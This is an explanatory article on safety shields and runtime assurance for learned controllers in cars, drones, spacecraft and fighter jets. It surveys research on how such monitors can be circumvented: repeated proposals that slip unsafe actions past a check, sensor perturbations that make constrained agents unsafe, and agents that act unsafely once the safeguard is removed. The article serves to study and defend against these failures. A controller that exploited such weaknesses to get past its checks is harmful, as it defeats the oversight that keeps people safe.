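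Mobileye's *AV Safety* page reports that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified its safety approach in May 2026 for *Level 4*, meaning cars that need no human driver under stated conditions. Einride, which operates electric lorries without a driver's cab, has published a voluntary safety self-assessment. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that the assessment describes backup steering, braking and computing, and follows standards that include ISO 26262. That standard deals with faulty electronics and software errors, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car whose parts all work can still make a bad driving decision.

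A certificate or a self-assessment describes how a company guards against accidents, whereas Waymo's crash statistics measure how often accidents happen. Mobileye may not have comparable figures from its own robotaxi service for some time, since CTech reports that the service is due to launch in a US city in 2027, after several delays. Waymo's figures cover the whole vehicle, so they can't separate the learned planner's contribution to safety from that of any checks on it. To judge a check separately, an outsider would need to know how often it overrides the planner and what braking rates it assumes on a wet road.

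## How a shield changes what the agent learns

If the policy tries to speed up towards a lorry and the shield brakes instead, the agent learns that accelerating there slows the car down. The shield and the environment together form a new MDP. Algorithms that converge on MDPs therefore also converge with a shield, as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out, as long as the shield's rules stay fixed during training. But the best policy for this new MDP may be dangerous without the shield.

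### Why learning can speed up or slow down

A shielded agent doesn't have to crash many times to learn what to avoid, so it can use its training to learn the task. This helps most when rewards are rare. In one of the article's demonstrations, a drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind displaces it. Agents whose shields allowed a 3% or 5% risk learned faster and earned more reward than an unshielded agent. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way round a building, which lowered its final reward.

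Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery ground next to lava. Agents shielded with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and rarely slipped into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

A restrictive shield can also slow learning, because it may block the exploration that leads to the best policy. It can also deprive the agent of experience in unsafe states, which can help it learn its task. An agent that never enters dangerous states gets no practice at escaping from them. If the safety model is wrong and a car ends up too close to a lorry anyway, the policy has to act in a situation it has never encountered.

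### Masking, replacing and projecting

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides shields by how they change the agent's choice. *Masking* is what a pre-shield does. It removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses, and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \text{ safe}} \pi(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for each safe action } a$$

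The other two methods are post-shields. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or a fixed one, such as braking. *Projection* picks the safe action closest to the agent's choice, as most safety filters do.

Suppose a policy speeds up with probability 50%, holds its speed with 30% and brakes with 20%, and the shield forbids speeding up. The car then behaves as follows:

| Method | Speed up | Hold speed | Brake |
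|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Masking | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Replacement by braking | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Only masking keeps the relative probabilities of the safe actions unchanged. Projection moves every unsafe choice to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries the most aggressive permitted action far more often than milder ones.

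The comparison covered two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane, with five learning algorithms and ten training runs for each. All three methods prevented every violation, while the unshielded agents still had some after training had converged. In the drone task, replacement with a random safe action earned the most reward on average and intervened less often than projection.

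Small numerical errors in projection sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. Projection also moves unsafe actions to the edge of the safe set, which tends to leave few safe actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent with almost no choice. Masking was easy with a short list of actions, but the researchers' version for continuous actions needs a safe range with the same centre as the full range. It would not work for the car 20 metres behind the lorry, which can accelerate at anything from −4 to 4 m/s² but has a safe range of −4 to −2.5.

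In a larger study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion after training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. *Runtime assurance* is the aerospace name for supervising an unverified controller with a simpler, verified mechanism. Agents trained with a projecting filter succeeded in docking earlier in training, but agents trained with a filter that switches to a *backup controller*, a form of replacement, earned high returns sooner and did better in the long run. Both studies used small simulated tasks, so the ranking may not hold for a car in traffic.

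### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the car earns a good reward for staying safe. The program can record this step in four ways:

1. It stores the proposed acceleration with the reward.
2. It stores the proposed acceleration with the reward minus a penalty for the intervention.
3. It stores the braking that took place, with the reward.
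4. It stores both the second and the third record.

From the first record, the agent learns that speeding up near a lorry is rewarded. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends linking the reward to the executed action, as the third record does, but experiments show that this can fail badly. *On-policy* algorithms, including the widely used *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, but the shield may choose an action that the policy almost never would.

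In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, storing the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, which usually changes the action more. The harm was clearest with PPO. Hamilton and colleagues found the same in docking, where PPO agents that learned from the executed action docked in at most 3% of tests, whether the safeguard was on or off.

In the drone task, the second record gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. It also beat the average of the unshielded agents. But a penalty can backfire if the agent finds that doing very little is the easiest way to avoid interventions.

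### What happens when the shield is removed

Hamilton and colleagues tested each trained agent 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off. In the docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and must arrive at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer and is about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres.

The table shows results for PPO in the two-dimensional version of the task. Both safeguards switch to a backup controller. One determines when to switch by simulating the backup controller's path, and the other by checking against a safe set fixed in advance. "Docked" lists the success rate with the safeguard on, then off. "Violations" is the average number of steps per test that broke a safety limit with the safeguard off.

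| Training | Simulated backup: docked | Violations | Fixed set: docked | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 73% / 27% | 144 | 60% / 47% | 132 |
| No safeguard, penalty for violations | 91% / 93% | 1 | 67% / 68% | 1 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 92% / 34% | 148 | 85% / 83% | 155 |
| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 73% / 46% | 148 | 88% / 89% | 1 |

Agents that trained with the simulated backup and no penalty showed dependence most clearly. Their success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the researchers switched the safeguard off. Dependence does not always lower the success rate, however. With the safeguard off, agents that trained with the fixed set and no penalty docked almost as often as with it on, but they broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps.

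Penalising interventions helped less reliably than the last row suggests. The researchers tried four kinds of safeguard, two of which used projection. In two dimensions, penalised agents kept to the speed limit after the safeguard was removed in only one of the four cases. In three dimensions, they did so, or nearly so, in three. One possible reason is that the penalty was only 0.001 per step, compared with at least 0.1 for speeding. An agent that relied on the safeguard for 108 steps, the average for penalised agents with the simulated backup, lost about 0.11 points and could still earn 1 for docking. Hamilton and colleagues left testing a larger penalty to later work.

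Chance also has a large effect on these results. The agents in the second row trained without a safeguard, so when tested without one they should dock about equally often in both halves of the table, but they docked in 93% of tests in one half and 68% in the other. The drop from 92% to 34% is stronger evidence of dependence on the safeguard, because it compares the same agents with and without it. In the pendulum task, agents trained with PPO showed this dependence only when they learned from the executed actions.

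*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that in a related test, switching off a safeguard and its penalty together roughly doubled a measure of error for a cart balancing a pole and tripled it for a quadrotor drone. The test can't separate the effect of the safeguard from that of the penalty.

For agents that train in simulation, where crashes are harmless, Hamilton and colleagues got consistently good results by penalising safety violations and training without the safeguard. A robot that learns in the real world needs its safeguard from the start, and for that case they recommend penalising the agent whenever the safeguard intervenes. Even then, years of safe operation behind a shield do not necessarily show that the policy is safe without it.

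### Safe but stuck

A shield that only forbids actions can leave an agent permanently stuck. Jin and colleagues trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put new obstacles on its usual route. The agent ran into them when it had no shield. When a shield replaced each unsafe move with a stop, the agent halted in front of the obstacles and never reached the goal, because its policy kept selecting the same blocked move.

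Their own shield replans when it detects danger. It copies the agent's value estimates for nearby cells and uses a model of the grid to simulate moves with the shield active. It then updates the copied estimates and takes only the first step of the new plan. When the shield checked only the next move, the agent got stuck in a loop. Looking one step further was enough to find a way round, and the routes were on average about 6% longer than the shortest. An occasional random safe move helps the agent escape any remaining loops.

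The researchers expect the agent to find the best route only if the obstacles stay still, the model is complete and the shield looks far enough ahead. Moving obstacles are much harder to handle because one that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, more than half of either test grid.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes what a shield must do to guarantee a *liveness* property, which is a requirement such as "the drone eventually arrives". The shield first has to keep the agent out of states from which it can no longer reach the goal, such as a battery too low for the remaining distance. That is enough if the agent keeps trying every permitted action from time to time, because it will then eventually reach the goal. Without that assumption, the shield has to force the agent towards the goal, and it may step in too early, when the agent would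 have got there by itself. One solution is to assign a penalty to each intervention and to each failure to make progress, and to balance the two.

A deadline avoids this difficulty by turning arrival into an ordinary safety rule, but the shield then has to track time. With one decision per second, a 30-minute deadline multiplies the number of states in the safety model by up to 1,800. Under a strict worst-case shield, there may also be no route that is certain to meet the deadline.

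### Verifying the policy and shielding the rest

Checking every action takes time, and most checks don't change the action. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) use verification to find where a finished policy needs a shield. They first selected five policies that had each steered an agent round obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world for 100 trials without a collision. The verifier found inputs that would make each of the five act unsafely. By the rule of three, 100 trials without a collision are compatible with a failure rate as high as 3%. In further runs, the collision rates were between 0.2% and 0.6%.

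The method has four main steps:

1. A program divides the range of possible inputs into regions and samples each one for unsafe actions.
2. A verifier tries to prove that the policy acts safely on every input in the regions where sampling found no problem.
3. The program merges the remaining regions, of which there were about 60,000 per policy, into a smaller number that it can search quickly. This may include some safe inputs, but that only costs time.
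4. At run time, the shield checks the policy's action only if the current input lies in one of those regions.

The shield was then active 29% to 45% of the time. With a full shield, the program had run 31 to 40 times slower than the policy alone. The new method reduced this to 13 to 22 times slower. Verification took about two hours per policy. In a second task, robot navigation without a map, the researchers skipped the verifier to save time, so the regions without a shield had only a statistical guarantee.

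An ordinary shield works with any policy, but these regions are valid only for the network that the verifier examined, so an engineer who retrains the policy has to run the verification again. The proof also depends on correct inputs, unless the verification covers every reading within a stated error, as in certified robustness.

### Attacks on agents trained to be safe

Training with a limit on average cost does not protect an agent from false sensor readings. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, found that the best policies for many such problems become unsafe under well-chosen errors in those readings. Standard attacks, which try to lower the return, did not always work against these agents. The researchers therefore designed one attack that maximises the safety cost and another that maximises the reward.

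An attack can make a constrained agent unsafe by increasing its reward, because such an agent often gives up reward to stay within its cost limit, for example by driving more slowly. If a false reading makes the gap to the lorry look longer, the car speeds up, earns more reward for progress and follows too closely. Anyone who monitors only the return would see an improvement. Liu and colleagues also propose a robust training method for such agents. TCRL, the 2026 method that trains on an estimate of the worst-case cost, addresses the same problem.

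### What each mechanism covers for the other

Adversarial training and a shield can make up for some of each other's failures. When the car is closing on the lorry at 10 metres per second, its adversarially trained policy allows for sensor errors of 2 metres, so it brakes at a reading of 14.5 metres. A shield that makes no allowance for sensor error forces full braking at a reading of 12.5 metres. The table shows the relative speed at which the car hits the lorry. In the "shield alone" column, only the shield brakes the car.

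| What goes wrong | Trained policy alone | Shield alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads 2 metres too long | no collision | 4 m/s | no collision |
| Policy fails to brake | 10 m/s | no collision | no collision |
| Both of these at once | 10 m/s | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Wet road limits braking to 3 m/s² | 3.6 m/s | 5 m/s | 3.6 m/s |

The policy's early braking compensates for the sensor error that the shield does not account for, and the shield corrects mistakes the policy still makes after training. Neither was designed for the wet road, so a car with both still crashes there. It also crashes when the sensor and the policy fail together.

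The benefit also depends on how the agent trained. If the shield was active during adversarial training and interventions carried no penalty, the adversary could rarely cause a crash, and the agent had little reason to learn to brake early. For a policy that depends on its shield in this way, the results in the last column of the table would match those in the "shield alone" column. In simulation, a designer can avoid this by training against the adversary first and adding the shield afterwards.

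## Runtime checks under uncertain observations and repeated proposals

The proof that a shield's braking rule is safe uses the true gap to the lorry ahead, but the shield has only a sensor reading. A reading that is 2 metres too long can therefore lead to a crash, and if the camera doesn't recognise the lorry, the shield has no gap to check.

### Keeping track of every possible state

A shield can allow for some of this uncertainty by keeping a list of every state the agent might be in. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) call this list the *belief support* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. After each action, a program works out which states could follow from those on the list and removes the ones that don't fit the new observation. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever list results.

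Suppose the drone in the earlier grid gets a reading that could mean either B1 or B2. Moving east is safe from B1 but would take a drone in B2 into the windy cell B3, so the shield blocks the move. If the drone flies west instead, it ends up in B1 either way, because a wall at the edge of the grid keeps a drone already in B1 from going further. B1 is now the only possible position, so the shield permits a move east.

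A list can be unsafe even when every state on it is safe. If a lorry blocks one of two lanes, for example, a car can be sure of avoiding it only if it knows which lane is blocked. The program therefore has to compute the winning region over lists of states instead of single states, and there are far more lists. One of the test tasks, in which a rover must manage its fuel, has 270 states and more than 10⁸¹ possible lists. Most of them never arise, and the program computed that shield in 6 seconds. In the worst case, though, the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model. Finding the policy with the highest return is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can solve every case.

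Carr and colleagues' shield requires a model of which transitions are possible, but does not need their probabilities. If the rule only forbids certain states, the model may also include transitions that never happen, as long as it includes all those that do.

The researchers tested the shield on six grid tasks. With one learning algorithm, unshielded agents broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, and shielded agents never did. Giving an agent the list of possible states without the shield did not make it safe. When the researchers switched the shield off abruptly during training, agents had 502 violations after training, compared with 5 when they phased it out gradually and 1,023 for agents that never had a shield. Phasing out a shield may therefore reduce an agent's dependence on it, but safety is not guaranteed once the shield is gone.

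### Estimating how often perception fails

A belief support does not distinguish a misreading that occurs in one in a million images from one that occurs in half of them. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) also use how often each error occurs. They assume that the designer knows how the vehicle moves and has labelled examples of what the perception system reports in each state. They use these examples to calculate a range for each error rate, much as other shields do for unknown transition probabilities.

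Suppose a lorry blocks the lane with a prior probability of 10%, and the camera misses between 2% and 8% of such lorries but always reports a clear lane correctly. A report of "clear" then lowers the probability of a lorry to between 0.2% and 0.9%. The shield uses the higher figure, so if it requires 99.5% confidence that an action is safe, it doesn't yet allow the car to hold its speed. A second "clear" report lowers that figure to 0.07%, and the shield then permits the action.

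This calculation assumes that each misreading depends only on the present state. A dirty lens can break this assumption by hiding the same lorry in image after image, so that a second report adds almost no information. The error-rate ranges also reflect the conditions in which the examples were collected. They remain valid if a new policy visits different states, but not if fog raises the error rates above the upper limits.

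Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four small tasks, including keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline of a runway. The shield was most useful where a belief support was too cautious and single estimates of the error rates were too optimistic. The version with a proof was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle them but has no such proof.

### Observations that arrive late

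A reading can also be correct but out of date. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for this case, and Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops them further. The shield works from the last state it received and some or all of the actions the agent has taken since. It permits a new action only if that action is safe in every state that could have followed.

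Suppose the readings are half a second old and the car is closing on the lorry at 10 metres per second. If the lorry is certain to have kept its speed, the true gap is 5 metres shorter than the reading, so full braking has to start at a reading of 17.5 metres instead of 12.5. If the lorry may have braked at 6 m/s² during that half second, the gap may be 5.75 metres shorter and the closing speed 13 metres per second. The car then needs 21.1 metres to match the lorry's new speed, so it has to start braking at a reading of about 27 metres, even if the lorry brakes no further.

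A program computes the shield by first solving the game without a delay and removing the lost states. It then repeats the calculation for a delay of one step, two steps and so on. A state that is lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so each round has fewer states to check. The worst-case computing time still grows exponentially with the delay if the shield stores every action since the last reading.

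The researchers tested the shields in CARLA on a more reckless version of the simulator's standard driver. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing without traffic lights, and the other car may brake or accelerate at any time. The model has about 1.1 million states. Computing the shield took 1.5 seconds with no delay in the model and 167 seconds with a delay of 1.5 seconds. The shields prevented a collision in every scenario tested. With longer delays they made the car brake earlier, and they often switched on and off during a single approach because the worst case assumed in their design did not happen.

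A second scenario had pedestrians at a crosswalk. The car occasionally reached states in which the shield permitted no action, because the model rounds distances and speeds. The car still broke no safety rule, but the proof does not cover those states.

The effect of delay is clearer in a grid task where a robot collects treasure while a child chases it, and the two must never collide. With a pre-shield, the robot collected an average of 50 treasures in 2,000 steps without a delay and 30 with a delay of three steps. Post-shields that chose replacement actions to keep the robot well away from danger intervened about a third less often at the longest delay, but the robot collected about three fewer treasures.

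### Valet parking

Cano Córdoba's thesis also describes a probabilistic shield for a car that parks itself. A learned controller follows a planned path through a simulated car park, and the shield can change only the controller's throttle and brake commands. The shield treats the pedestrians' positions as known and their movements as random. It permits an action if the chance of avoiding a collision is at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the best achievable chance. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and a best achievable chance of 75%, the shield would permit an action with a 45% chance of avoiding a collision. This rule always leaves at least one permitted action, but it allows the most risk when the car is already in danger.

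The tests compared the shield with an automatic emergency brake, which reacts to the expected time to collision. They used 20 arrangements of pedestrians and lasted 20 seconds each.

| Average over the tests | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian | 4.20 m | 3.95 m | 4.07 m |
| Time with emergency brake active | 19% | 8% | – |
| Use of brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
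| Jerk | 1.00 m/s³ | 0.93 m/s³ | 0.65 m/s³ |

The ride was smoothest with the shield alone, although jerk varied so much between tests that part of the difference may be chance. Cano Córdoba does not report collision counts, so the comparison is about comfort more than safety. The pedestrian model is also crude, because adults move at more than 2.5 metres per second on average and pick a new speed and direction at every step.

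The car runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and takes only actions that every shield permits. Two shields could in theory leave no permitted action, for instance if one required braking and the other required accelerating, but this never happened in the tests.

### Ten proposals instead of one

Some controllers propose several actions at once, or try again after a runtime check rejects an action. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the check can then be much less reliable than its error rate suggests.

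Suppose a statistical check wrongly admits any given unsafe action 5% of the time. A controller proposes ten actions, all of them unsafe, and carries out the first one that passes. The check refuses each with probability 0.95. If its errors are independent, it refuses all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 0.60. The probability that at least one unsafe action passes is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{10} = 0.40$$

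With 50 proposals it is 0.92. The controller doesn't have to be hostile for this to happen, only persistent.

The risk that at least one unsafe proposal passes depends on how the checks' errors are related. If all ten checks rely on the same faulty gap reading, they may all fail together, and the risk stays at 5%. The risk is highest if no two errors occur together, because the ten 5% chances then add up to 50%. For $k$ unsafe proposals and an error rate of $\alpha$ per check, the risk lies between $\alpha$ and the smaller of $k\alpha$ and 1.

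If most of the proposals are safe, the first to pass the check will usually be safe too. But a controller may collect all the actions that pass and choose the one with the highest expected reward. This could favour any unsafe actions among them, since keeping up speed in fog earns more reward for progress than slowing down.

A designer who knows there will be at most ten proposals can lower the error rate of each check to 0.5%. The probability of at least one error is then at most 5%, however the errors are correlated. This doesn't work if the controller can keep trying indefinitely.

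### Certifying a whole set of actions

Wan and colleagues' remedy is to certify a set of actions at once. The check builds the set from the observations and errs if the set contains any unsafe action. If the probability of an error is at most 5%, the risk at that decision is at most 5%, no matter how many actions the controller proposes or how it chooses them.

An unsafe action can pass the check only if it is in the permitted set. Whenever the set contains an unsafe action, the worst possible controller would propose it. The risk with that controller therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

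To build the set of allowed actions, the check can first calculate a range that contains the true state with 95% probability, then allow only actions that are safe for every state in that range. Suppose the gap reading is 14.5 metres and the true gap is at least 12.5 metres with 95% probability. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the set contains only full braking. If the agent proposes something else ten times, the check rejects all ten proposals, unless the range is wrong. A check based on the belief support works the same way, but replaces the range with a list of states that certainly contains the true state if the model is right.

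The range has to contain the true values of all the relevant quantities at once. If 13 quantities each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. The controller must also have no way to bypass the check, such as a rule that waives it when the controller reports high confidence.

Table-based shields and barrier functions already define sets of permitted actions, so retries do not weaken them as long as the state and the model are correct. Retries do weaken checks that test one action at a time, for example with a learned score or a few random simulations.

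### Situations that look alike

A check that refuses everything is always safe. Wan and colleagues' second theorem sets a limit on how useful a safe check can be when two situations look alike but need different decisions.

Suppose a car is travelling through fog at 30 metres per second. If the lane is clear, it can safely hold its speed. If a lorry has stopped ahead, it can't. The theorem relates three quantities:

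- *Wrongful admission*, $\alpha$, is the probability that the check admits an unsafe action when the lorry is there.
- *Lost usefulness*, $\beta$, is the probability that the check refuses to let the car hold its speed when the lane is clear.
- *Distinguishability*, $\delta$, is the total variation distance between the observations in the two situations. It is 0 if they look exactly the same and 1 if the observations always tell them apart.

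For every possible check,

$$\alpha + \beta + \delta \ge 1$$

When the lane is clear, the check lets the car hold its speed with probability $1-\beta$. Its decision depends only on the observations, so putting a lorry in the lane can lower this probability by at most $\delta$. The check therefore still lets the car hold its speed towards the lorry with probability at least $1-\beta-\delta$, so $\alpha \geq 1-\beta-\delta$.

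Suppose a detector reports "clear" 90% of the time when the lane is clear and 30% of the time when the lorry is there. Then $\delta$ is 0.6, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to at least 40%. A check that follows the detector has an $\alpha$ of 30% and a $\beta$ of 10%, which is exactly at the limit. To bring $\alpha$ down to 0.1%, the theorem requires a $\beta$ of at least 39.9%, but with this detector $\beta$ would be 99.7%. The check could act on only one in 300 of the "clear" reports, so it would almost always refuse to let the car hold its speed on a clear road.

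Taking more readings increases $\delta$ if their errors differ. If the fog makes the two situations look identical in every reading, $\delta$ stays at 0 however many readings are taken.

The car can still drive safely in fog by choosing an action that is safe in both situations. If it can see 50 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s², it can stop in time for the lorry from speeds of up to 20 m/s, or up to 18 m/s if its readings are half a second old. A designer can also rule out one of the situations in advance, for example by keeping other vehicles off the road. If neither is possible, the check has to hand control to a backup controller.

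### How small risks add up

Suppose the probability of a faulty set is at most one in a million at each decision. Over an hour of driving, with its 36,000 decisions, the probability of at least one faulty set is at most

$$36{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 0.036$$

or 3.6%. This bound holds however the errors are related. If they are independent, the actual figure is 3.5%. If they come in long runs, for instance because of a dirty lens, fewer hours contain an error and the figure is lower. Wan and colleagues add a separate term for the risk that the design itself fails, for example because the backup controller doesn't work as expected. An unsafe action doesn't always lead to a crash either, so 3.6% is not an estimate of the crash rate.

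Even so, the bound shows how strict the limit on each decision has to be. To meet the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for fatal accidents, one failure in a billion hours, the risk per decision would have to be below 3 in 100 trillion.

The designer can avoid adding up the risk from each decision by using ranges that contain the true state throughout the hour with, say, 99.9% probability. If the rest of the check is a fixed calculation with no random errors, the total risk from observations is 0.1%, regardless of the number of decisions. Such ranges are easy to justify if the sensor error has a firm limit, such as 2 metres. If large errors are rare but possible, the proof needs further assumptions about the errors and about how the vehicles move.

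### When the check is a learned predictor

All of this requires a way to calculate which actions are safe in each state. When the input is a camera image, engineers may instead train a neural network to evaluate the actions, as a shield for insulin dosing may rely on a learned forecast of blood glucose. In a *latent safety filter*, a network compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the *latent*. A *world model* predicts how the latent will change, and the filter uses the latent to evaluate each proposed action.

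The compression may discard whatever makes a situation dangerous. If a clear lane and a blocked one produce the same latent, $\delta$ is 0 for any filter that uses that latent, even if the original images were easy to tell apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) quantifies how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result. It groups recorded actions with similar latents into cells and counts the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. If this overlap is 30% of the safe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 30% of them to stop every recorded unsafe action. In a simulated navigation task, a separate network trained only on safety labels had the smallest overlap of three designs. Its filter also refused the fewest safe actions at the same permitted error rate.

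Mootz and colleagues use *conformal calibration* to set the permitted error rate. Given 99 recorded unsafe actions not used in training, the designer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their danger scores. A new unsafe action then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and passing, provided it comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. This limit holds even if the network is badly trained, though such a network will tend to refuse more safe actions. But a limit of 5% requires at least 19 recorded unsafe actions, and a limit of one in a million requires 999,999.

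Even if the filter admits at most 5% of unsafe proposals, errors could still be frequent. If one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, the filter may wrongly admit one in 20,000 of all proposals, which is nearly two an hour at ten decisions a second. The 5% limit also applies only to a single proposal from the controller used for calibration. Retraining the controller, or letting it retry after a refusal, changes which unsafe actions reach the filter. Wan and colleagues warn that this kind of calibration may not carry over to a different controller, as do Scarbro and Mangal.

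The world model can also be wrong about the future. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) reports hardware experiments in which some latents did not show whether the present state was safe. Others revealed a failure once it had happened but could not predict when it would start. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), an overly optimistic model may predict a harmless outcome for an unsafe action, so the filter intervenes too late. The paper proposes a filter that uses the model's recent prediction errors to set a range of possible outcomes, then judges each action by the worst outcome in that range. This makes the filter more cautious when the model has been inaccurate, but it can still fail if conditions change suddenly, before the errors show up.

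Wan and colleagues recommend confining all statistical uncertainty to the estimate of the state and leaving the decision to a fixed calculation. A learned network could supply the estimate, but only with a reliable error range. That range is difficult to establish for a camera, because a margin of 2 metres on the distance to a lorry doesn't help if the network didn't detect the lorry.

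## Runtime assurance in aircraft and spacecraft

When a runtime check refuses every action a controller proposes, something else has to take over. A car can usually brake to a standstill, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its backup must be able to fly too. Aerospace engineers usually arrange this with the *Simplex architecture*, which has four parts:

- an unverified controller, which may be a neural network or a person
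- a monitor, which predicts where the controller's command will lead
- a switching rule
- a backup controller, simple enough for engineers to verify

Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, express the switching rule as

$$u_{\text{actual}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{desired}} & \text{if the predicted state lies in } C \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

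where each $u$ is a command and $C$ is the safe set. Just as a car's safe set has to allow for its braking distance, $C$ may contain only states from which the backup can still recover.

### The latest moment to pull up

Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height each second. The backup takes 1.5 seconds to roll the wings level, during which the jet loses 150 metres, and then pulls up at 5 g. About 1 g of that offsets the jet's weight, and the other 4 g bend its path into a circle with a radius of 200²/(4 × 9.8), or about 1,020 metres. The jet loses another 1,020 × (1 − cos 30°), or 137 metres, before it levels off. The recovery therefore takes 287 metres.

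The designer adds a buffer of 50 metres, and the monitor runs ten times a second.

| Height now | Lowest point if the backup acts now | Lowest point if it acts one step later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 513 m | 503 m | pilot keeps control |
| 350 m | 63 m | 53 m | pilot keeps control |
| 340 m | 53 m | 43 m | switch |
| 287 m | 0 m | crash | too late |

The monitor switches to the backup at 340 metres, 3.4 seconds before the jet would hit the ground. If it switched half a second later, the jet would just touch the ground even with a perfect recovery. The calculation also depends on the backup performing as modelled. If the roll took a second longer, the jet would lose another 100 metres and crash, even though the monitor had switched on time.

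The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters compares a predicted escape path with a digital terrain map. According to the FAA VAIL Project, the buffer in such a system should allow for errors in the aircraft's position, the predicted path, the map and the timing. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet and was less than four seconds from the ground when the system rolled it upright and pulled up.

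The designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. A system that pulled up earlier would reduce the risk of hitting the ground, but pilots could not fly low-level missions with it. In testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.2% per recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. Holloman Air Force Base's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that it was still in service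 in May 2026.

Engineers built Auto GCAS for human pilots, and its record may not carry over to a neural network. The system returns control once the jet is on a safe path. A pilot who was distracted or briefly unconscious will probably fly normally after that, but a faulty network may dive again. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *recovery* guardrails, which prevent one particular violation, from *reversionary* ones, which hand the mission to another controller. Auto GCAS is a recovery guardrail. An aircraft without a pilot would also need a reversionary one, so that another controller could land it.

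### Learned controllers in a fighter

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight controllers. Its "safety trips" date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot, according to The Air Current. This is a Simplex design with a person as the final backup.

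AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights in December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the safety trips let engineers change an agent and fly it again within hours. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2023), reported no major issues but some differences between the flights and the simulations.

In 2023 the agents flew mock dogfights against F-16s with human pilots. They had learned through billions of simulations, which included no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The programme added structural limits before the flights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during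 the dogfights. That record covers only the pilots' interventions, so it gives little indication of how often an agent would have broken a limit without the aircraft's automatic protection.

More recently, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even 27 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 10%.

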